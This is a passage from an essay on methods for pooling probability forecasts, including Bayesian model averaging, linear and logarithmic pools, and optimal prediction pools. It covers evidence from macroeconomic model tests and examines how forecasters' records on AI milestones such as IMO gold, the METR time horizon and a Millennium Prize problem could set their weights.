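wᵢ(t) = wᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ wⱼ × (1 − Fⱼ(t)).

Experts A and B from the previous section, with their constant yearly chances and medians of 5 and 30 years, each start with a weight of 0.50. If the milestone hasn't arrived after 5 years, Bayesian model averaging multiplies A's weight by 0.50 and B's by 0.89. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64.

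| Years without the milestone | A's probability of waiting this long | B's probability of waiting this long | A's weight | BMA chance of arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 89% | 0.36 | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 79% | 0.24 | 34% |
| 20 | 6% | 63% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 50% | 0.03 | 22% |

The BMA forecast falls only because weight moves from expert A to expert B. In every row, A gives a 75% chance of arrival in the next ten years, and B gives 21%.

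If the milestone arrives at year t, the analyst uses each expert's density at that date instead. At year 5, A's density is 0.069 per year and B's is 0.021, so A's weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.77. By then everyone would know the date, so the new weights would only help with forecasts of other milestones. Arrival after about 15.5 years would favor B, because A expected the milestone much sooner.

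One arrival date can't move the weights very far toward A, because even immediate arrival would multiply A's odds by only six, for a weight of 0.86. Years without the milestone can push A's weight close to zero, but this takes decades. Confident forecasts of very near dates can be tested sooner. Suppose one expert gives a 65% chance of arrival before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and another gives 5%. If 2028 begins without the milestone, the first expert's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

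### Pooling before or after the update

Suppose five years pass without the milestone arriving, and the analyst returns to A and B. She could condition her original pool on this, which gives a 40% chance of arrival in the next ten years. Or she could ask both experts for their current forecasts, 75% and 21%, and average them with equal weights again, which gives 48%.

The two answers differ because the linear pool with fixed weights isn't externally Bayesian, a requirement that Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, traces to Madansky (1964). The logarithmic pool meets this requirement. When the experts all learn the same fact, each multiplies her density by the same function L(t), which here is 0 for dates that have passed and 1 for later ones. The logarithmic pool raises each of these factors to the power of the expert's weight and multiplies them. Since the weights sum to one,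 the product is L(t), the same factor the analyst would use to update the pool directly. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a converse result, that an externally Bayesian rule must be a logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one if the pooled density at each date depends only on that date and on the experts' densities there.

For A and B, the logarithmic pool gives a 55% chance of arrival in the next ten years, whether the analyst asks at the start, after 5 years without arrival or after 30. This is hard to defend by year 30, because A's forecast still has as much influence as B's even though A gave a wait that long less than a 2% chance.

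Yang argues that external Bayesianity is not a good requirement when experts start from different beliefs. In his example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then both learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only their new opinions and trusts them equally would give mild and severe a 50% chance each. But Alice had given an outbreak only a 10% chance, so an equally weighted linear pool of the original forecasts, once updated, gives a 91% chance that the outbreak is severe.

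Yang proposes a weaker requirement, that the order shouldn't matter when the experts already agreed on the probability of every outcome the new evidence rules out, because we then learn nothing from the evidence about who is the better forecaster. Linear pools satisfy this requirement. If two experts gave the same probability to each year before 2030, reaching 2030 without the milestone would leave their weights unchanged.

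In another proof, he assumes that the combined view preserves any preference the experts share, and that it never becomes less favorable to an option when every expert values that option at least as highly as before. Under these conditions, the only fully externally Bayesian rule is to adopt one expert's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. The logarithmic pool avoids this result because it violates the conditions. In the previous section's example, it gave 34% to a period to which both experts had given 20%.

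Some statisticians doubt that consistency matters here. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites Lindley and others for the objection that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. That may be fair for a survey that only describes a group's opinions. But if an agency spends money based on pooled probabilities, inconsistent ones can lead it to make commitments that lose money whatever happens.

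In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) illustrates the problem with a button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never does. Alex gives each theory a 50% weight and never changes it, so he always gives the next press a 25% chance of making a sound. This implies a 1 − 0.75³ = 58% chance of at least one sound in the first three presses, even though Alex thinks there is only a 50% chance that the button can make a sound at all.

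An analyst who resets A and B to equal weights at the start of every year makes the same mistake. She gives each year a 7.6% chance of arrival, the average of 12.9% and 2.3%, which gives a 55% chance within ten years, compared with 48% from her original pool. The logarithmic pool gives almost exactly the same 55%, because for two experts with constant yearly chances both procedures amount to averaging those chances.

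BMA resolves the conflict by updating the weights. Suppose that after five years the analyst asks A and B for their current forecasts and gives them weights of 0.36 and 0.64. She gets 40%, the same as from conditioning the original pool. She can't calculate these weights from the experts' current distributions alone, so she needs a record of what they forecast five years earlier.

### Davidson's forecast of AGI

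Davidson used the same updating method in his own forecast. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He averaged simple statistical rules, not experts' forecasts. Each rule treats AI research since 1956 as a series of trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, each calendar year is one trial.

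A rule's most important input is its first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. In Davidson's standard version, a rule that starts at 1/γ gives a chance of 1/(γ + n) after n failed years. A rule that starts at 1/100 therefore gives a chance of 1/164 after the 64 failed years to 2020.

The failures also change the weights. A rule that starts at 1/100 gave a 61% chance of no AGI by 2020, and one that starts at 1/1,000 gave 94%. If they begin with equal weights, they end with 39% and 61%. Davidson compared the resulting forecasts with those from weights that never change:

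| First-trial probabilities, equally weighted in 1956 | Weights in 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 7%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Davidson thought first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100 were the most plausible. Within that range, 64 years without AGI changed the weights only modestly, and updating them changed the forecast by less than one percentage point. The update matters more when one of the rules gave a high probability of AGI before 2020.

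Davidson also assigned a weight to the hypothesis that AGI can't be built. This hypothesis gives a 100% chance of no arrival, so its weight can only rise while AGI hasn't arrived. Starting at 20%, the weight reaches 23% by 2020 if the alternative is a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 67% if that probability is 1/10. Davidson found the rise to 67% implausible and took it as a reason to reject first-trial probabilities as high as 1/10.

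For his central estimate, he gave initial weights of 30% each to rules that count trials in calendar years, in researcher-years and in computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he considered defensible gave chances from 1% to 18%. He chose the initial weights by intuition, and the width of this range suggests that such judgments affected the answer far more than the updating did.

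Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025. That condition has now been met, but few people who follow AI would conclude that AGI by 2036 has become less likely since 2021. His framework deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so the estimate falls by the same amount whether those five years brought rapid progress or none. He offered its output as a starting point for people to adjust.

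### Can an expert be a "model"?

The same problem arises when the candidates are experts. BMA weights should depend on the probability that each expert gave to all the relevant evidence, but surveys mostly ask about the date. Suppose that during the five years without the main milestone, AI passes an intermediate test. Assuming the milestone hadn't arrived, A gave this an 80% chance and B gave it 30%. A's probability for the combined evidence is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, and B's is 0.89 × 0.30 = 0.27. A's weight therefore rises to 0.60, whereas an analyst who looked only at the missing milestone would have lowered it to 0.36.

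Experts can also revise their forecasts in ways that their original distributions don't imply. A's original distribution implies that, after five years without the milestone, A will still give a 75% chance that it arrives in the next ten. If A says 90% instead, A has either learned something else or abandoned the original view. If A has learned something else, the weight should reflect how well A predicted the new information. If A has abandoned the original view, it isn't clear that A's old record should count for or against the new one.

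A more basic difficulty is what it would mean for an expert to be "true". A statistical model describes a process that could have generated the data, so it makes sense to ask whether it did. An expert's distribution for AGI usually summarizes several scenarios, and the expert may have averaged over theories that contradict each other. If A believes that current methods will be enough and B believes that AI needs a breakthrough, the analyst can sensibly treat the weights as the probabilities that each theory is right. If both experts give some credence to both theories, the analyst would do better to ask each expert for a forecast under each theory and put the weights on the theories. This would also stop a popular view from gaining weight just because many panelists share it.

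Two experts can also both be right. In the earlier example of two calibrated experts with separate indicators, the event happened 94% of the time when both said 80%. BMA gives 80% whatever the weights are, because it assumes that only one expert is correct and so can't combine what each of them knows.

Some statisticians therefore treat the experts' forecasts as data. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this the "supra-Bayesian" approach. The decision-maker starts with her own prior, estimates how likely the experts would be to give these forecasts if the milestone arrived in 2030, 2040 and so on, and applies Bayes' theorem. This doesn't require any expert to be "true", but she does have to judge how accurate the experts are and how strongly their errors are related, which is difficult when they have no track record.

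Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that a linear pool can also result from this approach. Suppose the decision-maker's own probability for an event is p and the experts' probabilities are q₁, …, qₙ. If she can specify in advance only what she expects the experts' answers to be on average, and her method must satisfy a consistency condition, her updated probability is λ₀p + λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ. If λ₁ is 0.3, her probability rises by three percentage points when the first expert's rises by ten. This weight is how much she responds to that expert, and she can choose it without believing there is a 30% chance that the expert is right and everyone else is wrong.

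## What macroeconomic density forecasting found when it compared the methods

Macroeconomists have enough data to test whether BMA's concentrated weights produce good forecasts. Geweke and Amisano also scored the forecasts that several other methods would have made with the same three models on which they saw BMA's weights collapse.

### Three models of the US economy

The models come from three families that central banks use. A vector autoregression predicts each economic series from recent values of all of them. A dynamic factor model assumes that a few hidden factors drive many series. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model starts from a theory of how households, firms and the central bank behave. For each quarter from 1966 onward, the economists fitted all three using only data from earlier quarters and recorded the probability density each assigned to the next quarter's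 values of seven series, including output growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate.

*Prediction with Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2011), a set of slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, defined "prediction quality" as the geometric mean of the densities a method gave to the actual outcomes. The ratio of two methods' quality is e^d, where d is the average difference between their log scores per quarter. BMA's quality was 0.73 times that of an equally weighted linear pool, so BMA gave the outcomes about 27% less density in a typical quarter. A longer paper, *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012), extended the test to the end of 2011. The figures in the middle column are derived from its log scores.

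| Quality relative to the equally weighted pool | 1966–2010 (slides) | 1966–2011 (2012 paper) | 1985–2007 (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, updated every quarter | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| BMA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Dynamic factor model alone | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DSGE model alone | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Vector autoregression alone | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

Over the full period, equal weights performed best in both versions, slightly ahead of the weights that had scored best on past quarters and far ahead of BMA, which did no better than the best single model. The journal version, Amisano and Geweke (2017), lists using an equally weighted pool as one of two steps that substantially improve forecasts.

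The other step is to make each model's forecast less confident by accounting for uncertainty about its parameters, instead of using only their most probable values. In the 2012 paper, this raised the forecast density at the actual outcomes by 50% on average, and pooling with equal weights then raised it by another 42%.

BMA did badly partly because the early evidence outweighed all the later evidence. In the volatile years before 1985, the factor model beat the vector autoregression by 68 log points. From 1985 to 2007, a calmer period known as the Great Moderation, the vector autoregression was the best of the three models, but it made up only 27 of those points. At that pace, BMA would have needed 58 years to return the two models to equal weights. When Amisano and Geweke restarted BMA in 1985 with equal weights, it soon gave more weight to the vector autoregression and scored almost as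 well as the equally weighted pool.

### The optimal prediction pool

An optimal prediction pool is a linear pool with the weights that would have scored best so far. If pᵢ(yₛ) is the density that model i gave in advance to the outcome in quarter s, the analyst chooses the weights that maximize

Σₛ ln[w₁p₁(yₛ) + w₂p₂(yₛ) + … + wₙpₙ(yₛ)],

where the sum covers all past quarters. In the real-time version, she recalculates the weights every quarter.

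Optimal weights depend on what each model adds to the others, whereas BMA weights depend on how well each model forecasts alone. If an analyst moves a little weight from the current pool, with density p, to model i, with density pᵢ, the pool's log score for quarter s changes in proportion to pᵢ(yₛ)/p(yₛ) − 1, where yₛ is the observed outcome. The total log score therefore rises if this ratio of densities has averaged more than 1 across quarters.

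In the earlier example, an event happens 40% of the time, one forecaster always says 30%, and another always says 60%. If the first forecaster has all the weight, the ratio for the second is 0.6/0.3 = 2 when the event happens and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 when it doesn't. The average ratio is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 1.14, which is above 1, so the second forecaster should get some weight. The geometric mean is only 0.94, which is why BMA gives that forecaster less and less weight. Because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, a source can have a worse log score than the pool and still improve it.

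In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) combined models of US stock returns and found that models that were clearly inferior on their own still had positive weights. The pools substantially outperformed their best members. Removing one model can also reduce another's positive weight to zero, so an optimal weight doesn't measure a model's quality.

In the macroeconomic test, all three models tended to do badly in the same quarters, but not equally badly. Over the 50 quarters that were hardest for the models to predict, the factor model scored almost as well as the pool. The vector autoregression fell behind the pool only in those quarters, and did best when the economy was easy to predict. Pooling the two models helps in much the same way as holding shares that fall at different times.

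### The forecast combination puzzle

Over any past period, the best fixed weights can't score worse than equal weights, since equal weights are one of the options. But when forecasters estimate weights from past data and use them to combine future forecasts, equal weights often score better, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Weights and pools for a Norwegian density combination* (Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2010) cites several studies that found this for point forecasts, but also one study of density forecasts that favored weights based on past performance.

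The usual explanation is estimation error. With hindsight, the best fixed weights for the three US models over 1966–2011 were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, which would have scored only 0.14 points more than equal weights over the 184 quarters. The weights that Amisano and Geweke estimated in real time changed as each quarter's data came in and scored nearly 7 points less.

The trade-off is easiest to see with point forecasts. Suppose two forecasters are right on average, their errors have variances of 1 and 1.44, and the correlation between the errors is 0.5. The best weight on the first forecaster is 0.68, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, so knowing the best weight would reduce the variance by 0.039. If the analyst has to estimate the weight from n past forecasts, her estimation error adds roughly 0.871/n to the variance. With 20 past forecasts,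 this is 0.044, which is more than the 0.039 reduction. With 100, it is 0.009, and estimating the weight is worthwhile. Each additional forecaster gives her another weight to estimate, which adds a similar amount of error.

Equal weights therefore do best when the sources are of similar quality or the record is short. Amisano and Geweke point out that their three models had all survived years of competition in macroeconomic forecasting, so none was likely to be very bad. When one model stood out, estimated weights did better than equal weights. During the Great Moderation, the best weights in hindsight gave the vector autoregression 0.89, and a real-time optimal pool that started afresh in 1985 beat equal weights by about 4 points.

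### Tests that favor other methods

Bjørnland and colleagues compared methods at Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, using many more models: 144 for GDP growth and 84 for inflation. They forecast year-on-year rates from 1999 to 2008. One of their weighting schemes makes each model's weight proportional to the exponential of its total past log score, which is the formula for BMA weights with equal priors. The table gives average log scores. (Those for inflation can be positive because a narrow density can exceed 1.)

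| | GDP, 1 quarter ahead | GDP, 4 quarters ahead | Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | Inflation, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the best past log score | −1.56 | −1.88 | 0.26 | −0.45 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | −1.48 | −1.84 | −0.09 | −0.89 |
| Linear pool, score-based weights | −1.28 | −1.82 | 0.26 | −0.46 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | −1.39 | −1.77 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
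| Logarithmic pool, score-based weights | −1.22 | −1.76 | 0.38 | −0.39 |

The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool for both variables, at all four horizons and with every weighting scheme. Score-based weights beat equal weights in 14 of 16 comparisons. For inflation one quarter ahead, the linear pool assigned 41% more density to the outcomes with score-based weights than with equal weights.

These results are almost the reverse of those for the US, probably in large part because of the choice of models. Many of the Norwegian GDP models were simple regressions on a single indicator, and an equally weighted pool gives the worst of them as much weight as the best. A linear pool of such scattered densities is also likely to be too wide, which would favor the narrower logarithmic pool. The Norwegian evidence is weaker than the US evidence because it covers only about 40 quarters and includes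 no significance tests. The models with the largest weights also changed considerably over the decade.

*Combining Inflation Density Forecasts* (Kascha and Ravazzolo, 2009) supports this explanation. Kascha and Ravazzolo used similar sets of a dozen models to forecast inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand one, four and eight quarters ahead. They found that neither linear nor logarithmic pools were clearly better. Score-based weights were marginally the best for the United States, where two models were much better than the rest, but substantially worse than equal weights for the other three countries.

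Even so, choosing a single model was a poor strategy. In 11 of the 12 combinations of country and horizon, at least two of the pooling methods beat the model that had done best in the past. Kascha and Ravazzolo's proof also implies that a linear or logarithmic pool with fixed weights always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members' log scores. An analyst who pools with equal weights will therefore do at least as well, on average, as one who picks a model at random.

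BMA also does better in calibration tests than in the US log score comparisons. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, tested whether outcomes fell where a range of normal densities predicted. Most models failed at least one test. The equally weighted average was among the best calibrated for output growth, particularly a year ahead, and BMA was among the best for inflation, particularly a quarter ahead. Rossi and Sekhposyan didn't test which method forecast more accurately. Their results don't contradict the theorem that pools of calibrated forecasts are too spread out, because most of the individual models weren't calibrated.

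### Weights that change over time

If different models do well in different periods, the analyst may want weights that adapt. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2013), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, combined two versions of a DSGE model. One included financial frictions, which make borrowing more expensive when borrowers are weak or risky, and the other didn't. They let the weight on the first version drift according to

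λₜ = Φ(xₜ), with xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where Φ is the normal CDF, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Each new outcome updates the estimate of λₜ. Because x tends to return to zero, old evidence gradually loses its influence and the weight drifts back toward one-half.

They scored forecasts of average output growth and inflation over the coming year, using the data available at the time, from 1992 to 2011.

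| | Total log score |
|---|---|
| Drifting weights | −258.5 |
| Model with financial frictions alone | −259.6 |
| Equal weights | −260.4 |
| Optimal fixed weights, re-estimated in real time | −264.7 |
| BMA | −275.6 |
| Model without financial frictions alone | −306.3 |

The drifting pool's weight on the model with frictions rose from 0.4 in early 2008 to almost 0.8 a year later, as the financial crisis spread. BMA's weights swung between extremes and were often higher for the wrong model. Over two decades, the drifting pool beat equal weights by only 1.9 points.

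The model with frictions also forecast better than equal weights, but few forecasters would have chosen it in advance. It did worse than the other model in the calm years of the 1990s, and before the crisis several central banks relied mainly on a model without frictions. Equal weights kept the less popular model in the forecast with a modest loss of accuracy.

### Whether disagreement should widen the forecast

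The forecasters' disagreement, meaning the variance of their means, makes a linear pool wider. Whether it should depends on how well the forecasters judge their own uncertainty. If mᵢ is forecaster i's mean, m is the average of these means and y is the outcome, then

(m − y)² = average of (mᵢ − y)² − average of (mᵢ − m)².

For example, if one forecaster expects growth of 2%, another expects 4% and the outcome is 3.5%, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The average forecast of 3% has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 1 equals the forecasters' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their forecasts from 3%.

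If the forecasters' stated variances match their squared errors on average, the pooled mean has an expected squared error equal to their average variance minus the disagreement between their means. The linear pool's variance is their average variance plus that disagreement, so it is too large by twice the disagreement. An analyst could remove half of the excess by shifting all the distributions to a common mean before pooling them.

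For the three US models, this correction would have made little difference to the pool's variance. Disagreement between the models made up 4% to 7% of that variance, depending on the series, or 6% to 10% after adjusting for there being only three models. Amisano and Geweke still attribute the pool's improvement over the individual models to disagreement. Extreme outcomes were more common than the models implied, so the pool's extra width was useful. The models also tended to disagree most when the economy had been behaving unusually.

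The correction would matter much more for AI forecasts, but it would probably make them worse. In the LEAP survey, disagreement made up just over half of the total variance, so it was slightly larger than the average of the panelists' own variances. By the formula above, the panelists' average squared error can't be smaller than their disagreement, because (m − y)² is never negative. Their own variances will therefore be slightly too small overall even if the panel's average forecast turns out to be perfect, and any error in that forecast will make the shortfall larger. Unless the curves fitted to the panelists' answers seriously understate their uncertainty, removing the disagreement would leave a forecast that is too narrow.

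### Surveys of professional forecasters

Surveys of economists resemble expert forecasts of AI milestones more closely than statistical models do, because the forecasters use judgment and can change their methods at any time. The European Central Bank has run one such survey since 1999. Its panelists forecast growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area one, two and five years ahead (Paredes, 2022).

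Estimating a separate weight for every panelist is difficult because of estimation error, which is also the reason behind the forecast combination puzzle. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* calculated weights that maximize the log score of the survey's density forecasts of growth and inflation. It concluded that this approach is viable even with many forecasts, provided that the analyst constrains the weights. Constraints reduce the effect of estimation error by limiting how far a short run of good or bad forecasts can move the weights.

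Long horizons shorten the useful record further. The survey has run for about 27 years, enough for only five non-overlapping five-year periods. Five-year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters cover mostly the same events, so their errors provide much less evidence than the same number of independent errors would.

The average can also change because panelists join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five economists give 10%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 70% chances that inflation will exceed 3%, for an average of 30%. If the last two skip the next round, the average falls to 10%. Similarly, rescaling estimated weights after someone leaves gives the remaining panelists more influence than their forecasting records justify.

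*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (February 2026) addresses this by maintaining an estimate for every forecaster, including those who skip a round, and updating it from the relationships among the panel's forecasts. In the European survey, this method predicted inflation more accurately than equal weights and was better calibrated, particularly when turnover was high. The study is part of a recent move toward more flexible Bayesian combinations, including Bayesian predictive synthesis. Chernis (2025) notes in *Predictive density combination using Bayesian machine learning* that the linear pool is a special case of Bayesian predictive synthesis. Combining human forecasts can therefore work better than taking a simple average, but this result comes from a long-running survey that asks about the same variable in every round.

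### One outcome every quarter

All these tests could score forecasts of the same variables repeatedly. The tests of the US models covered 184 quarters of outcomes for seven series, so an analyst could learn which model to trust and revise that judgment if it proved wrong. Even then, the estimated weights didn't reliably beat equal weights, and BMA's weights were hard to reverse once they had settled.

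An AI milestone supplies only one date. The years before it arrives also provide some evidence, but much less than the same number of years of growth figures. Ten years without the milestone would count against every expert who expected it early, but wouldn't show which of the others had the best forecast.

A single outcome can also be misleading. The last quarter of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, was one of the hardest for all three US models to predict, and the DSGE model gave the outcome the highest density of the three. An analyst who had seen only that quarter would have preferred the DSGE model to the factor model, which beat it by 13 log points over the full 46 years.

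## Setting weights from forecasters' records on AI milestones

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but forecasters have also answered questions about nearer milestones, and some of those questions have resolved. If the answers show who forecasts AI well, an analyst could use them to set the weights in BMA or in a score-weighted linear pool.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest public record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025, scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

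One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the report, gives the probabilities assigned to this as 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for domain experts. An analyst who starts both groups at a weight of 0.50 multiplies each weight by the group's probability, which gives 0.0115 and 0.0430, and divides by the total of 0.0545. The superforecasters' weight falls to 0.21 and the experts' weight rises to 0.79, even though the experts' forecast was also badly off.

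Language models also did better than either group expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Repeating the calculation for each result moves the weights much further.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts' weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.79 |
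| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.90 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.97 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.98 |

Four outcomes have turned even odds into odds of 65 to 1, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An analyst who counts only the AI questions would therefore give the superforecasters almost no weight, while the full set of questions provides little reason to move away from equal weights.

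Results on climate questions are also relevant to AI milestones, because they suggest another explanation for the experts' success on AI. Experts and superforecasters both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. The AI results may therefore reflect specialists' general optimism about their own fields as much as any special insight into AI.

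Thirty-eight questions are also too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. Suppose that each of 38 independent events has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 20%. The second forecaster will have the better total log score if nine or fewer of the events happen, which has about a 25% chance. With 169 people to compare, some will have excellent records through luck alone.

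Combining the forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, but it did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to questions about slow-moving quantities. Even so, an analyst could reasonably include a trend extrapolation in the pool as one more forecast.

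### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report a median answer of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave answers above 81%, and a quarter gave answers below 30%.

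An AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which settled the question 14 years early. Two experts who started with equal weights and answered 81% and 30% would now have weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

This calculation uses only whether the problem was solved by 2040, so an expert who expected a solution in 2039 gets as much credit as one who expected it in 2026. Suppose two experts both gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, but one gave 50% by 2030 and the other only 10%. Scoring them on the 2040 question leaves their weights equal, while scoring them on a 2030 question would change the weights to 0.83 and 0.17. It would be better to base the weights on the probability density each expert gave to the actual date, if the survey collected enough answers to estimate it.

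Questions of the form "by 2040" create a less obvious problem, because they can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If mathematicians and AI had made no progress on the seven problems, the question would have stayed open for another 14 years, and nobody would have scored the skeptics' forecasts in that time. An analyst who scores only resolved questions will therefore favor people who expect fast progress, whether or not they are right.

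For example, suppose ten unrelated milestones have a 2040 deadline, and two have happened by 2026. One expert gave each milestone a 40% chance of happening by 2026, and another gave each 20%. If only the two resolved milestones are scored, the first expert's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.80, because she gave each of them twice the probability that the second expert did. But she gave each of the other eight only a 60% chance of still being open, while the second expert gave 80%. Including those eight multiplies her odds by (0.6/0.8)⁸, or about 0.10, and her weight falls to 0.29. The second expert's forecasts implied that two of the ten would happen by 2026, which matches the outcome. The correction is simple, but it requires experts to give probabilities for intermediate years as well as for the deadline.

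### METR's time horizon

LEAP's panelists have also forecast METR's time horizon, and those forecasts can be scored much sooner. METR gives AI agents software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance is 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

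When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected over eight months.

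The horizon has almost certainly passed 3.5 hours since then, though its exact value is unclear. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite the panelists were asked about, and by August it had added no newer model. It published a new suite in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The week may refer to 50% success, but if the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from 3.1 hours in early May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quotes and criticizes an extrapolation from a broader capability index that had reached 26.7 hours by September 1.

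All three medians therefore look much too low, but how this should affect the weights is less clear. Suppose the outcome is 14 hours and the analyst compares the experts, whose median is 3.4 hours, with the public, whose median is 3. She fits a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to each group's forecasts, using the same relative width for both. The experts' weight rises from 0.50 to 0.89 if the middle half of their distribution runs from 2.8 to 4.2 hours, but only to 0.55 if it runs from 1.7 to 6.7 hours. A gap of 24 minutes between two bad forecasts can therefore produce a preference of about eight to one, because the score depends on the tails of the curves. LEAP usually doesn't collect percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the analyst's choice of curve largely determines the weights.

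Measurement error adds to the difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Dividing 14 hours by 2.3 still leaves 6 hours, so the forecasts would be too low in any case, but the weights depend on the size of the miss, which is uncertain.

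Equal ratios on this scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

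When a benchmark changes, it can be unclear which version's score should count, and a panelist whose forecast was correct on the old task suite could be marked wrong on the new one. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

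LEAP met a similar problem with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems whose question set changes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly problem set soon after the survey closed. The organizers will count the best score as at least 33%, even if later sets are harder. With only 15 problems in the set, the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

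### Many questions, one trend

The tournament's four AI outcomes clearly weren't independent tests, because anyone who had foreseen how fast language models would improve after 2022 would have raised all four probabilities. The calculation that gives a weight of 0.98 assumes they were independent.

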